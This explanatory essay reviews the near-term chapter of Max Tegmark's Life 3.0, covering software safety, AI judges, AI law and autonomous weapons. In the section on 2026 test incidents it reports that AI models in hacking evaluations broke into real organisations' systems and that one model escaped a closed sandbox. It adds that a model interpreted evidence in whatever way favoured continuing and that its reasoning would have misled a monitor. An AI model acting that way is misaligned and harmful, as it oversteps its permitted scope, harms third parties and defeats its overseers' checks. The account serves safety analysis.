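# Near-term AI in Max Tegmark's Life 3.0: software failures, courts, weapons and jobs

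## The chapter's four questions and its case for safer software

*Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is a popular science book by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in August 2017. Three years earlier he had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which supports research on AI safety. In *When Machines Run Amok*, a review for The Wall Street Journal, Rose ranked him with Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among that field's leading advocates. Much of the book concerns machines more capable than people, but Chapter 3, "The Near Future: Breakthroughs, Bugs, Laws, Weapons and Jobs", covers the period before them.

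Tegmark (2017) asks four questions in this chapter. How can engineers make AI systems do what people want "without crashing, malfunctioning or getting hacked"? How can legal systems become fairer and more efficient, and keep pace with the technology? How can weapons become smarter without setting off an out-of-control arms race? How can automation raise prosperity without leaving people short of income or purpose?

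In 2017, Tegmark wrote that AI still had "a long way to go" with language and did miserably on Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles that take common sense to solve. In one pair, included in the sive.rs reading notes on *Life 3.0*, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it, and the task is to work out who "they" are. He did not promise human-level AI within our lifetime.

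By December 2026, language models resolve such pronouns without trouble and carry out long technical tasks without human guidance. In hacking tests at the developer Anthropic, single runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In an interview with Sana Labs after the book came out, Tegmark recalled that only four years earlier most of his colleagues had thought anything as smart as ChatGPT was decades away. Tegmark was similarly cautious about language in the chapter.

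### Why trial and error runs out

Tegmark argues for taking up the first question early. People have made technology safe by learning from mistakes. They discovered fire, burned things down, and then invented the fire alarm and the extinguisher. That method works as long as society can bear any single accident. More powerful technology can cause worse accidents, and at some point one accident could outweigh all the benefits. The safety work for such technology has to come before the accident.

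The first step is well supported. Tegmark notes that yearly deaths in industrial accidents fell from about 14,000 in 1970 to 4,821 in 2014, while the machinery grew more powerful. The argument depends most on the third step, which rests on extrapolation. The chapter's software disasters do little to support it, since engineers survived and learned from every one of them.

In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected to how much Tegmark wants solved in advance, including most of ethics, computer security and decision theory. Hanson also thought the worry presupposed an AI far better than humans at applying general skill to new subjects. This second objection applies more to the later chapters than to this one, because software that runs something important enough can cause an unbearable accident without being superintelligent. The first objection is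 more awkward for this chapter, because engineers who act before any accident has happened must guess which failures to prevent.

### Four ways for software to fail

In an interview with PRI (2017), Tegmark said the practical aim was to turn "today's buggy and hackable computers" into AI systems that people can trust. He divides the work into verification, validation, control and security.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, or in Tegmark's phrase, "Did I build the system right?" In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket exploded shortly after launch because its software tried to store too large a number in 16 bits. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed unverified software and lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

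Validation addresses the question "Did I build the right system?" It fails when the specification, or an assumption behind it, is wrong. Tegmark's example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within the hour. The trading programs did what they were written to do, but their programmers had made assumptions about markets that did not hold that afternoon. More checking against the specification would have saved Knight Capital but would not have prevented the Flash Crash. The Ariane loss could also count as a validation failure, because the code came from the smaller Ariane 4, where the number had always fitted.

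Control is the ability of a human operator to monitor a system and change its behaviour. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to 55 million people in the United States and Canada, after a software fault disabled the alarm that should have warned operators in an Ohio control room. Security is protection against deliberate attack. Attackers search for bugs that other people might trigger only by accident. The Morris worm of 1988 spread through software flaws in networked Unix computers. Heartbleed, which researchers disclosed in 2014, was a missing check in a widely used encryption library that let outsiders read secrets from a server's memory.

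### How far proof can go

Tegmark puts particular hope in verification by mathematical proof, which covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only some. His example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can access). Researchers produced a machine-checked proof that its code matches its specification. He admits that learning systems are harder to verify. A neural network's behaviour depends on a vast number of trained values, and no programmer wrote down what each is for.

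Six years later Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, built a whole safety programme on this hope. It has four stages:

1. An AI system discovers the knowledge or algorithm a task needs, probably with a neural network.
2. People, with AI help, write a formal specification of what the finished program may and may not do.
3. AI turns the algorithm into ordinary code, either by writing it directly or by extracting it from the network.
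4. AI finds a proof that the code meets the specification, and the code carries that proof with it.

Chips and operating systems would then not run powerful code that lacked a valid proof, and drones and DNA synthesisers would check a proof before acting.

The scheme depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, but Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker of only 300 lines of Python. People can therefore verify a proof without trusting the AI that found it. Splitting a problem also greatly shortens the search. If finding a proof of length 2*n* takes a search through 2^(2*n*) candidates, finding two separate halves takes 2^*n* + 2^*n*. For *n* = 20, that is about two million candidates instead of a trillion.

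In 2023 the fourth stage was a forecast. Tegmark and Omohundro suspected that automated proof was in a "pre-revolution stage". The best evidence was an AI prover from Meta that had proved 82.6% of a standard library of theorems, up from 56.5% for an OpenAI system two years earlier. They were right. By late 2026 AI systems were solving long-open problems in mathematics, some with proofs that software had checked line by line.

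The second stage has not advanced in the same way. A proof applies to a formal model, and the objection to the programme is that the physical world and human aims are both hard to express in one. In a passage reproduced in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already warned that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. He doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a real system would behave well, unless its design needed too many resources to run. Tegmark and Omohundro concede part of this. Their list of unsolved problems includes trustworthy sensors and the error introduced by using a formal model to represent a physical device.

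On human aims, they set aside requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and propose to begin with easy ones, such as that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. Even that requirement is incomplete, because a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. Proofs that are easier to produce make verification easier but leave validation about as hard as it was in 2017.

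### The 2026 test incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed accidents that fit Tegmark's four terms fairly well. Developers test their models' hacking ability with exercises in which the model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the environment, supplied by the outside firm Irregular, was open to the internet, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, among test records that its first search had missed.

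Verification failed first, because the environment was not isolated as required and nobody had checked. Anthropic calls the missing check "validation", which shows how loosely engineers use these terms. Validation in Tegmark's sense failed because of the assumption that anything a model could reach was part of the exercise. The instructions set no limits on where it could look. Control failed because nobody was watching live, and Anthropic's staff found the first three cases only afterwards, in a review of 141,006 test runs. Security failed at the victims' end, where the models got in by basic means such as weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

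Anthropic first judged this to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but withdrew that judgement in September. Its researchers had re-run the Claude Mythos 5 model from chosen points in its record with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and recklessness. In a simulated replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning persuaded the monitor too.

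That last fault does not fit well into the 2017 scheme. Engineers can verify a network's isolation against a plain requirement, but no one has formally specified what it means to weigh evidence fairly. Anthropic stresses that the models pursued only their assigned task and hid nothing, and it believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

Other developers had similar trouble. Meta reported that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service during a test, and Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Star, 2026). OpenAI's case differed because its models used a previously unknown flaw to escape an environment that was actually closed, and then entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. In Google's three cases, the model ended each intrusion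 when it found that the company was real, according to Willison (2026), who adds that Google knew in July but said nothing until a newspaper asked.

All of these accidents were bearable, and the developers learned from them. Anthropic has since added live monitoring and tests for this behaviour. But its audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe, and problems missed before release are the part of Tegmark's argument that should worry people.

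### Driverless cars and the Autopilot figure

Tegmark expected AI to make roads safer, and for one company, Waymo, the evidence is now strong. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's robotaxis with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that the robotaxis' crash rate was 68% lower and their injury crash rate 81% lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

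Waymo's own figures, which cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than its benchmark for human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. That second figure means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo builds the benchmark from police records for passenger cars on the same types of road, excluding freeways, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Serious crashes are so few that one more or one fewer in a single city can swing the local rate. This matters for a dispute in New York, where a group claimed that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire fleet but a higher rate of serious ones per mile. Miller (2026) calls the claim simply wrong.

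Waymo's safety advantage does not seem to come only from having newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study over 25.3 million miles, in which bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids. A fairer objection is that, as Quartz (2026) reports, Waymo's cars keep to city roads that the company has already mapped.

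None of this carries over to other makers. EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) counts 14 crashes in 800,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxis, which had human supervisors. Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers implies about four over the same distance. The sample is small and the definitions of a crash differ slightly, but the figures suggest that the robotaxis crash more often than human drivers.

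The chapter's only crash statistic for Tesla, 40% fewer crashes with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, has not held up well. It came from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which in January 2017 compared the rates of airbag-deployment crashes before and after Tesla installed Autopilot's steering component, Autosteer. Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm, sued for the data and published *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). NHTSA had counted 86 such crashes over 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 over 235.9 million miles after it, a fall from 1.33 to 0.81 per million miles.

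For many of the 43,781 cars, the records did not show the mileage at installation, and NHTSA left out miles it could not assign to the period before or after. Leaving out miles raises a crash rate, and the gaps were mostly in the records of cars with little or no recorded mileage from before installation, so the "before" rate came out too high. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59% after installation, from 0.76 to 1.21. The 40% figure should therefore not be used, but the rise does not show that Autopilot causes crashes, because these cars were only 13% of the total and the rates cover all driving, with the system on or off. According to Claims Journal (2019), NHTSA said at the time that it was reviewing the report "with interest".

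NHTSA's later work points to a failure of control. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) links Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. The system encouraged drivers to trust it and did too little to keep them watching the road.

### Phishing, hacking and defence

Tegmark also imagined a phishing email that seems to come from a credit card company, followed by a call in a friendly AI-generated voice that the victim takes for human. Criminals have adopted AI tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists scams and fraud among seven kinds of abuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such case studies cannot show how often a cloned voice works or how much money people lose to one.

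Tegmark saw "little indication that defense is winning" against hacking in general. Attackers have since gained a good deal from AI. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using AI on an "industrial scale". That September, Google described intruders whose AI agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

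Defenders have the same technology. Techzine describes two Google systems: Big Sleep searches for unknown flaws, and CodeMender helps repair them. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release in spring 2026 and, as Fortune (2026) reported, gave a small group of trusted organisations access through Project Glasswing. Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that researchers record, and that share has stayed steady while AI has made flaws easier to find.

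That deserves only limited weight, because a steady share of a growing total is still a growing number of attacks. The measure also misses intruders who don't need a flaw because they have somebody's password, as in the credential thefts Google described. Tegmark's cautious sentence still holds.

On cyberwar, Tegmark argued that the more a country automates, the more damage an enemy can do by hacking its systems, from cars and aircraft to power grids and banks. The Next Web reports that state-backed groups from China and North Korea use AI to look for flaws, and that Russia-linked groups have used AI-generated decoy code against Ukrainian targets. These uses fall far short of crippling an economy.

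## AI judges and laws about AI

Tegmark asks how courts might use AI and how laws should deal with it. On courts, he starts from the idea that judging is a kind of computation, with evidence and laws as input and a decision as output. Software could therefore do the job in principle, and he calls such a system a robojudge.

If every defendant faced a copy of the same AI judge, or "robojudge," the outcome would no longer depend partly on who heard the case. The copies could hear all pending cases in parallel, so nobody would wait years for a trial. Each could also draw on knowledge from every field relevant to the case, including the latest forensic science, at a fraction of a human judge's cost. Tegmark writes that robojudges may one day be "both more efficient and fairer, by virtue of being unbiased, competent, and transparent," in a passage quoted in Undark's *In 'Life 3.0,' Max Tegmark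 Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*.

Tegmark also has doubts about AI judges. Bugs and hacking would affect verdicts, and an error in a program that every court uses would affect all of them. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* cited Google research suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a language model's training data for as little as $60. Training data can also carry human prejudice into the system. And people may be unable to follow a neural network's reasoning, so Tegmark asks whether it is enough to tell convicted defendants that the system learned from a lot of data and reached this verdict.

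Tegmark leaves open whether courts should use AI only for advice, let it rule subject to appeal to a human judge, or make its rulings final. If the AI only advises, the judge has to catch its mistakes before ruling. If its rulings can be appealed, the losing side has to notice a mistake and be able to afford the appeal, whereas nobody catches mistakes in final rulings.

### Hungry judges

Tegmark cites a parole study as evidence against human judges. He reports that Israeli judges denied about 35% of cases right after breakfast and over 85% right before lunch. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 decisions by eight judges over 50 days. It found that favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session and jumped back after a food break.

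The finding depends on the cases being heard in random order. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, collects reasons to doubt that they were. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed court staff and learned that the panel tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and usually left prisoners without a lawyer until last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Lawyers with several clients may also have presented their strongest cases first.

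Scheduling could produce the same pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and rejections 5.2, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will hear mostly rejections in the last minutes. The psychologist Andreas Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires, working through 10,000 cases in random order under a time limit. The share of favourable rulings still dropped sharply towards the end of a session.

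Chatziathanasiou's conclusion that there is no hungry-judge effect now looks too strong. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) studied 804 newly collected rulings from the same setting and found that the grant rate fell from 60% to around 30% during a session. The decline remained when they accounted for lawyers, and they found little sign that scheduling was the main cause. But two of the four researchers also wrote the original study, and the new study relies on officials who said the order of cases was random, which contradicts what court staff had said.

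Some effect probably exists, though a smaller one than Tegmark reported, and nobody has shown that hunger causes it rather than tiredness. It also matters outside the courtroom, since Meier and colleagues estimate that a 10-point rise in the chance of parole cuts the chance of returning to prison by about 6 points. They suggest making judges take breaks, a much simpler remedy than a robojudge.

Differences between judges are better evidence for Tegmark's view. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Buckland, a former British justice secretary, cites one US judge who granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another who granted it to 88%. Their cases are unlikely to have differed that much. Using a single program would remove this disparity, but Buckland points out that a program trained on past asylum rulings would learn any prejudice in them and apply it consistently.

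### What "unbiased" can mean

The best-known test of a supposedly unbiased machine examined COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. US judges consult the scores when deciding matters such as bail and sentencing. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk.

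The maker, Northpointe, replied that a score meant the same thing for both groups. Of the people rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend. Both sides had their arithmetic right. An invented example shows how that can be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged correctly | 30 | 18 |
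| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders caught | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50, or 40% | 12 of 70, or 17% |

The false positive rate is the share of people wrongly flagged among those who do not reoffend. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that it follows from three other numbers:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *c*

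Here *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, *v* the share of flags that are right, and *c* the share of reoffenders caught. In the example *v* and *c* are both 0.6, so the last two terms multiply to 0.4 in each group. The first term is 1 for group A but only 3/7 for group B. If the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot have the same *v*, *c* and false positive rate for both. To lower group A's false positive rate to group B's 17% while keeping 60% of flags right, the score could catch only about 26% of group A's reoffenders. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a closely related result at about the same time.

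So a court can't simply order an unbiased program, because somebody has to choose which kind of error to equalise. The same arithmetic applies to human judges who predict reoffending, although they rarely leave the records that would show it. The data are also a problem, because courts and police record arrests and charges, not crimes. Buckland notes that marginalised groups appear more often in these records partly because of biased policing. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests accurately and still be unfair.

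### How language models judge

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had done the same experiment behaved like the model.

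They also tried to make GPT-4o judge more like a human, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and the two researchers lightly edited, suggests that this behavior is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. The experiment cannot support that, because the researchers changed only the prompts, not the training.

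Posner and Saran argue that judges need to depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes, and that a machine that rules like a student is probably a worse judge than a professional. But their experiment varied how likeable the defendant seemed, which many people would want a judge to ignore, so it cannot distinguish wisdom from favouritism. In a conversation with Rapoport, a law professor, the bankruptcy judge Norton says that if the law compels a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it". She may then add a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider. A robojudge that only applied the rules would not press for change in this way.

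A follow-up used the drier question of which state's law a court elsewhere should apply after a car accident in Kansas or Nebraska. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got facts or law wrong, while AI models made no mistakes. The researchers counted every departure from the law as an error, which is fair for a fixed rule but less so for a flexible standard, because a standard leaves judges some discretion. The results support Tegmark's view for disputes with a definite legal answer.

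Posner's main objection to going further is that a model can write a plausible opinion, but the reasons in it may not be what produced its decision. This is a problem for the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's argument in *Chief Justice Robots* that if AI could regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions, and was safe from hacking, people should in principle accept it as a judge. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found essentially no relationship between how highly researchers rated models' legal reasoning and whether the models' predictions matched the court's rulings. A court's ruling is not always right, but a persuasive opinion is clearly weak evidence of a sound decision.

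### What courts have tried

Nearly all the AI in use in courts is advisory. Researchers surveyed 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied (Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026). Of those, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 5.4% did so daily (Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*). One in three permitted or encouraged AI in their chambers, while 20% formally prohibited it (Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*). Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

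The largest trial covered 1,559 judges in Pakistan, about half of the country's trial judges. Pakistan had 2.26 million cases pending at the end of 2024. Some of the judges received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on GPT-4 that finds the ten most relevant passages among about 129,000 rulings and laws and writes an answer with citations. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports an increase of 1,848 resolved cases a year per district. This supports Tegmark's claim about efficiency but doesn't show whether the rulings were right.

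The safety of AI advice depends on how well people check it. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Both later acknowledged that staff had used AI to help draft them, as PYMNTS notes. Formally, a human had decided each case, but nobody caught the errors before the rulings went out. Chatziathanasiou cites an experiment in which warnings about a machine's limits did little to stop people from relying on it too much.

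In interim guidance that same month, the US federal judiciary told courts to verify AI output and cautioned them against delegating decisions to AI. The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and the Act's preamble states that humans must make the final decisions. The duties for such systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Purely administrative tools are not classed as high-risk, but Buckland cautions that software that allocates cases to judges could influence outcomes without deciding anything.

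The American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes outside court, has an AI arbitrator built on OpenAI's models. It takes the parties through their dispute and drafts a decision on who should win. It handles only cases that rest entirely on documents, and Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT* reports that a human takes part at every stage, including the final award. The AI's draft is therefore advice, though it is written as a finished ruling. If the association dropped the human review, the AI's decisions would come close to the final rulings Tegmark describes, because US courts overturn arbitration awards only on narrow grounds.

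Writers often cite Estonia as an example of machine rulings that can be appealed. Buckland repeats a 2019 report that the country's justice ministry was exploring robot judges for claims under €7,000, but in 2022 the ministry denied having any such project.

### Rules for AI companies

Tegmark reports Elon Musk's view that government officials should understand what AI companies are doing before regulating it. He also suggests that careful companies might favour rules that bind their less careful rivals.

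The Next Web reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over the test break-ins. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research of that kind.

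The United States has no equivalent federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which is very close to Musk's idea of "insight". Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

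Company leaders have asked for rules, as Tegmark thought they might. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for leading developers, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit.

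A careful company and a self-interested one might ask for the same law, so a company's support cannot settle that charge. Which companies the law would burden is better evidence. Rich companies can more easily afford outside testing, which supports Sacks's case. The waiting period weakens his case, because it would first slow down whichever company was ahead, and that could well be Anthropic.

### Driverless cars, faked evidence and machine owners

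Tegmark relays a suggestion from the legal scholar David Vladeck that when a self-driving car crashes, the car itself should be liable. Cars would have to hold their own insurance. Models with good safety records would get low premiums, and badly designed ones would cost too much to insure.

The UK gets much of the same result without making the car a legal person. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an authorised company is responsible for how the car drives itself, and the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for it. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Insurers can already offer lower premiums for safety records as good as Waymo's, whoever holds the policy.

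In the United States, juries decide liability case by case. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and one-third on Tesla, and most of the sum was punitive damages. Two California juries had sided with Tesla in 2023. Much of the argument in these cases is about how to divide blame between driver and maker, a question that doesn't arise when a car has no driver.

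Tegmark also asks whether people would accept a government that tracks everyone's whereabouts if the records could give them a reliable alibi against convincing fake videos. US courts have so far relied on ordinary rules of evidence, which require whoever submits a video to show that it is what they claim. In September 2025 a California judge threw out a housing dispute after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a crude deepfake of a witness.

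Tegmark asks whether machines could also own money and property if cars can hold insurance. Machines might then come to own most of the economy, and he points out that corporations, which are not human either, already do. No major legal system currently lets an AI system own property in its own right, and Utah has passed a law against recognising AI as a legal person. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US company law leaves a way round this, because software could control a company that has no human members.

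## Autonomous weapons and the arms race

Tegmark's third question concerns weapons that choose their own targets. The chapter reprints an open letter from July 2015 that he helped to organise, also published by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015). The letter defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". This includes armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet set criteria. It excludes remotely piloted drones, for which a person makes every targeting decision, and cruise missiles, which fly themselves to a target that somebody has already chosen.

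Automated ship defences fit the definition fairly well. They detect incoming missiles and shoot them down faster than a sailor could react, and militaries have used them for decades, as CNAS's *Should we fear killer robots?* (2017) points out. The letter's proposed ban would not cover them because it applies only to "offensive" autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

Drones that are hard to classify are now common in Ukraine. A pilot picks out a vehicle on a video feed and locks on to it, and the drone steers itself for the last few hundred metres. Under the letter's definition, the drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. But if the software loses the vehicle and locks on to a similar one nearby, the software has selected the target, and the drone would then count as autonomous.

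Governments have long disagreed about where that line is. At a UN meeting in 2015, some argued that existing systems already qualified as autonomous weapons, while the United Kingdom said that such weapons "do not and may never" exist, according to CNAS (2015). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries did not agree on a text defining them until September 2026.

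### What a person in the loop adds

Many people would first address the danger by keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each decision before the machine acts. Tegmark tests this idea on three incidents.

In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing, but when the crew checked the ship's computer, it showed the plane descending. The system had reassigned a tracking number and was giving them data on a different aircraft. The captain believed he was under attack and approved the shot.

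In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US ships dropped small depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and the captain, who thought war might have begun, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, one of three officers who had to agree, refused. This account relies largely on what crew members remembered decades later. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed five incoming US missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. A satellite had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket flames. Tegmark dates this to 9 September, but it happened on 26 September.

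A person had to approve the shot in the *Vincennes* case too, so approval alone is a weak safeguard. Petrov had his own reason to doubt the machine, since he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The captain of the *Vincennes* had only minutes to decide during a skirmish with Iranian gunboats, and he depended on the ship's system for much of what he knew about the aircraft. Three dramatic cases cannot show how often people catch such errors, but they suggest that people need time and independent information to do so.

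An investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, described by Longreads, reported that Israel's military used a system called Lavender in Gaza to choose human targets from patterns of behaviour with "little human oversight". Officers told the investigators they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target. Israel disputes this account and says its use of data technology complies with international law. If the officers are right, a person was formally in the loop but had very little involvement in the decision.

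Speed also gives armies a reason to remove the human operator altogether. Tegmark imagines a dogfight between a drone that responds instantly and one that waits for instructions from a pilot halfway around the world, and asks which would win.

### The argument for a ban

According to the letter, if any major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". Because the weapons need no rare or costly materials, they would become cheap and armies would mass-produce them. They would then reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. In the chapter, Tegmark adds that small rogue states and armed groups would gain most from such a race, and he argues that great powers should want a ban because they are already dominant.

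Tegmark's precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons is the ban on biological weapons. Henry Kissinger told him that he had persuaded President Nixon to support that ban by arguing that the United States, already a superpower, had more to lose than to gain from a race to build such weapons. Soviet violations weaken the precedent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for about two decades, and the treaty had no inspection system that could have exposed it.

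Inspecting autonomous weapons would be harder still. CNAS notes that the technology in a self-driving car could also guide a weapon. A drone that waits for a person's approval may differ from one that doesn't by a few lines of code. Inspectors can count drones, but they cannot easily determine what software an army will load in wartime. Even so, a ban could discourage open sales and large-scale production.

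Others object that a ban might lead to more deaths. In an article that Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* disputes, the technology journalist Evan Ackerman argued that nobody could stop armed robots from arriving, and that people should ask whether the robots could fight with fewer wrongful deaths than human soldiers. A machine does not panic or take revenge. According to the sive.rs notes, Tegmark responds by asking whether it would be easier to ensure that an enemy's autonomous weapons are perfectly ethical than to ensure that nobody produces them. This is a good reply to anyone who wants a rule requiring ethical machines, but it doesn't answer a country that simply wants its own weapons to be more careful and would lose that option under a ban.

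### The *Slaughterbots* exchange

In November 2017, three months after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find people and kill them with a small explosive charge. Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, argued in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) that the film was good propaganda but a poor argument for a ban.

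Scharre accepted that the technology existed but objected to four assumptions about how people would use it, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes: that governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence would exist, that governments would fail to keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists would be able to mount large coordinated attacks. He also thought that terrorists could already get the basic technology. If so, a treaty between states would do little to keep it from them.

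Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Tegmark replied in January 2018. Their main argument was that a few people could launch any number of weapons that need no individual supervision, whereas a thousand rifles need a thousand people to fire them. They therefore called such drones potential weapons of mass destruction, even though each one kills a single person.

In his final response, Scharre pointed to two recent attacks by armed groups and said he expected more. One used 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and the other used three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. He wrote in CNAS (2018) that the remaining dispute had as much to do with politics and how institutions react as with engineering. The computer security researcher Weaver agreed with the film about defences, calling it a hard research problem to stop such drones, partly because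 police can't spread secret military systems across cities.

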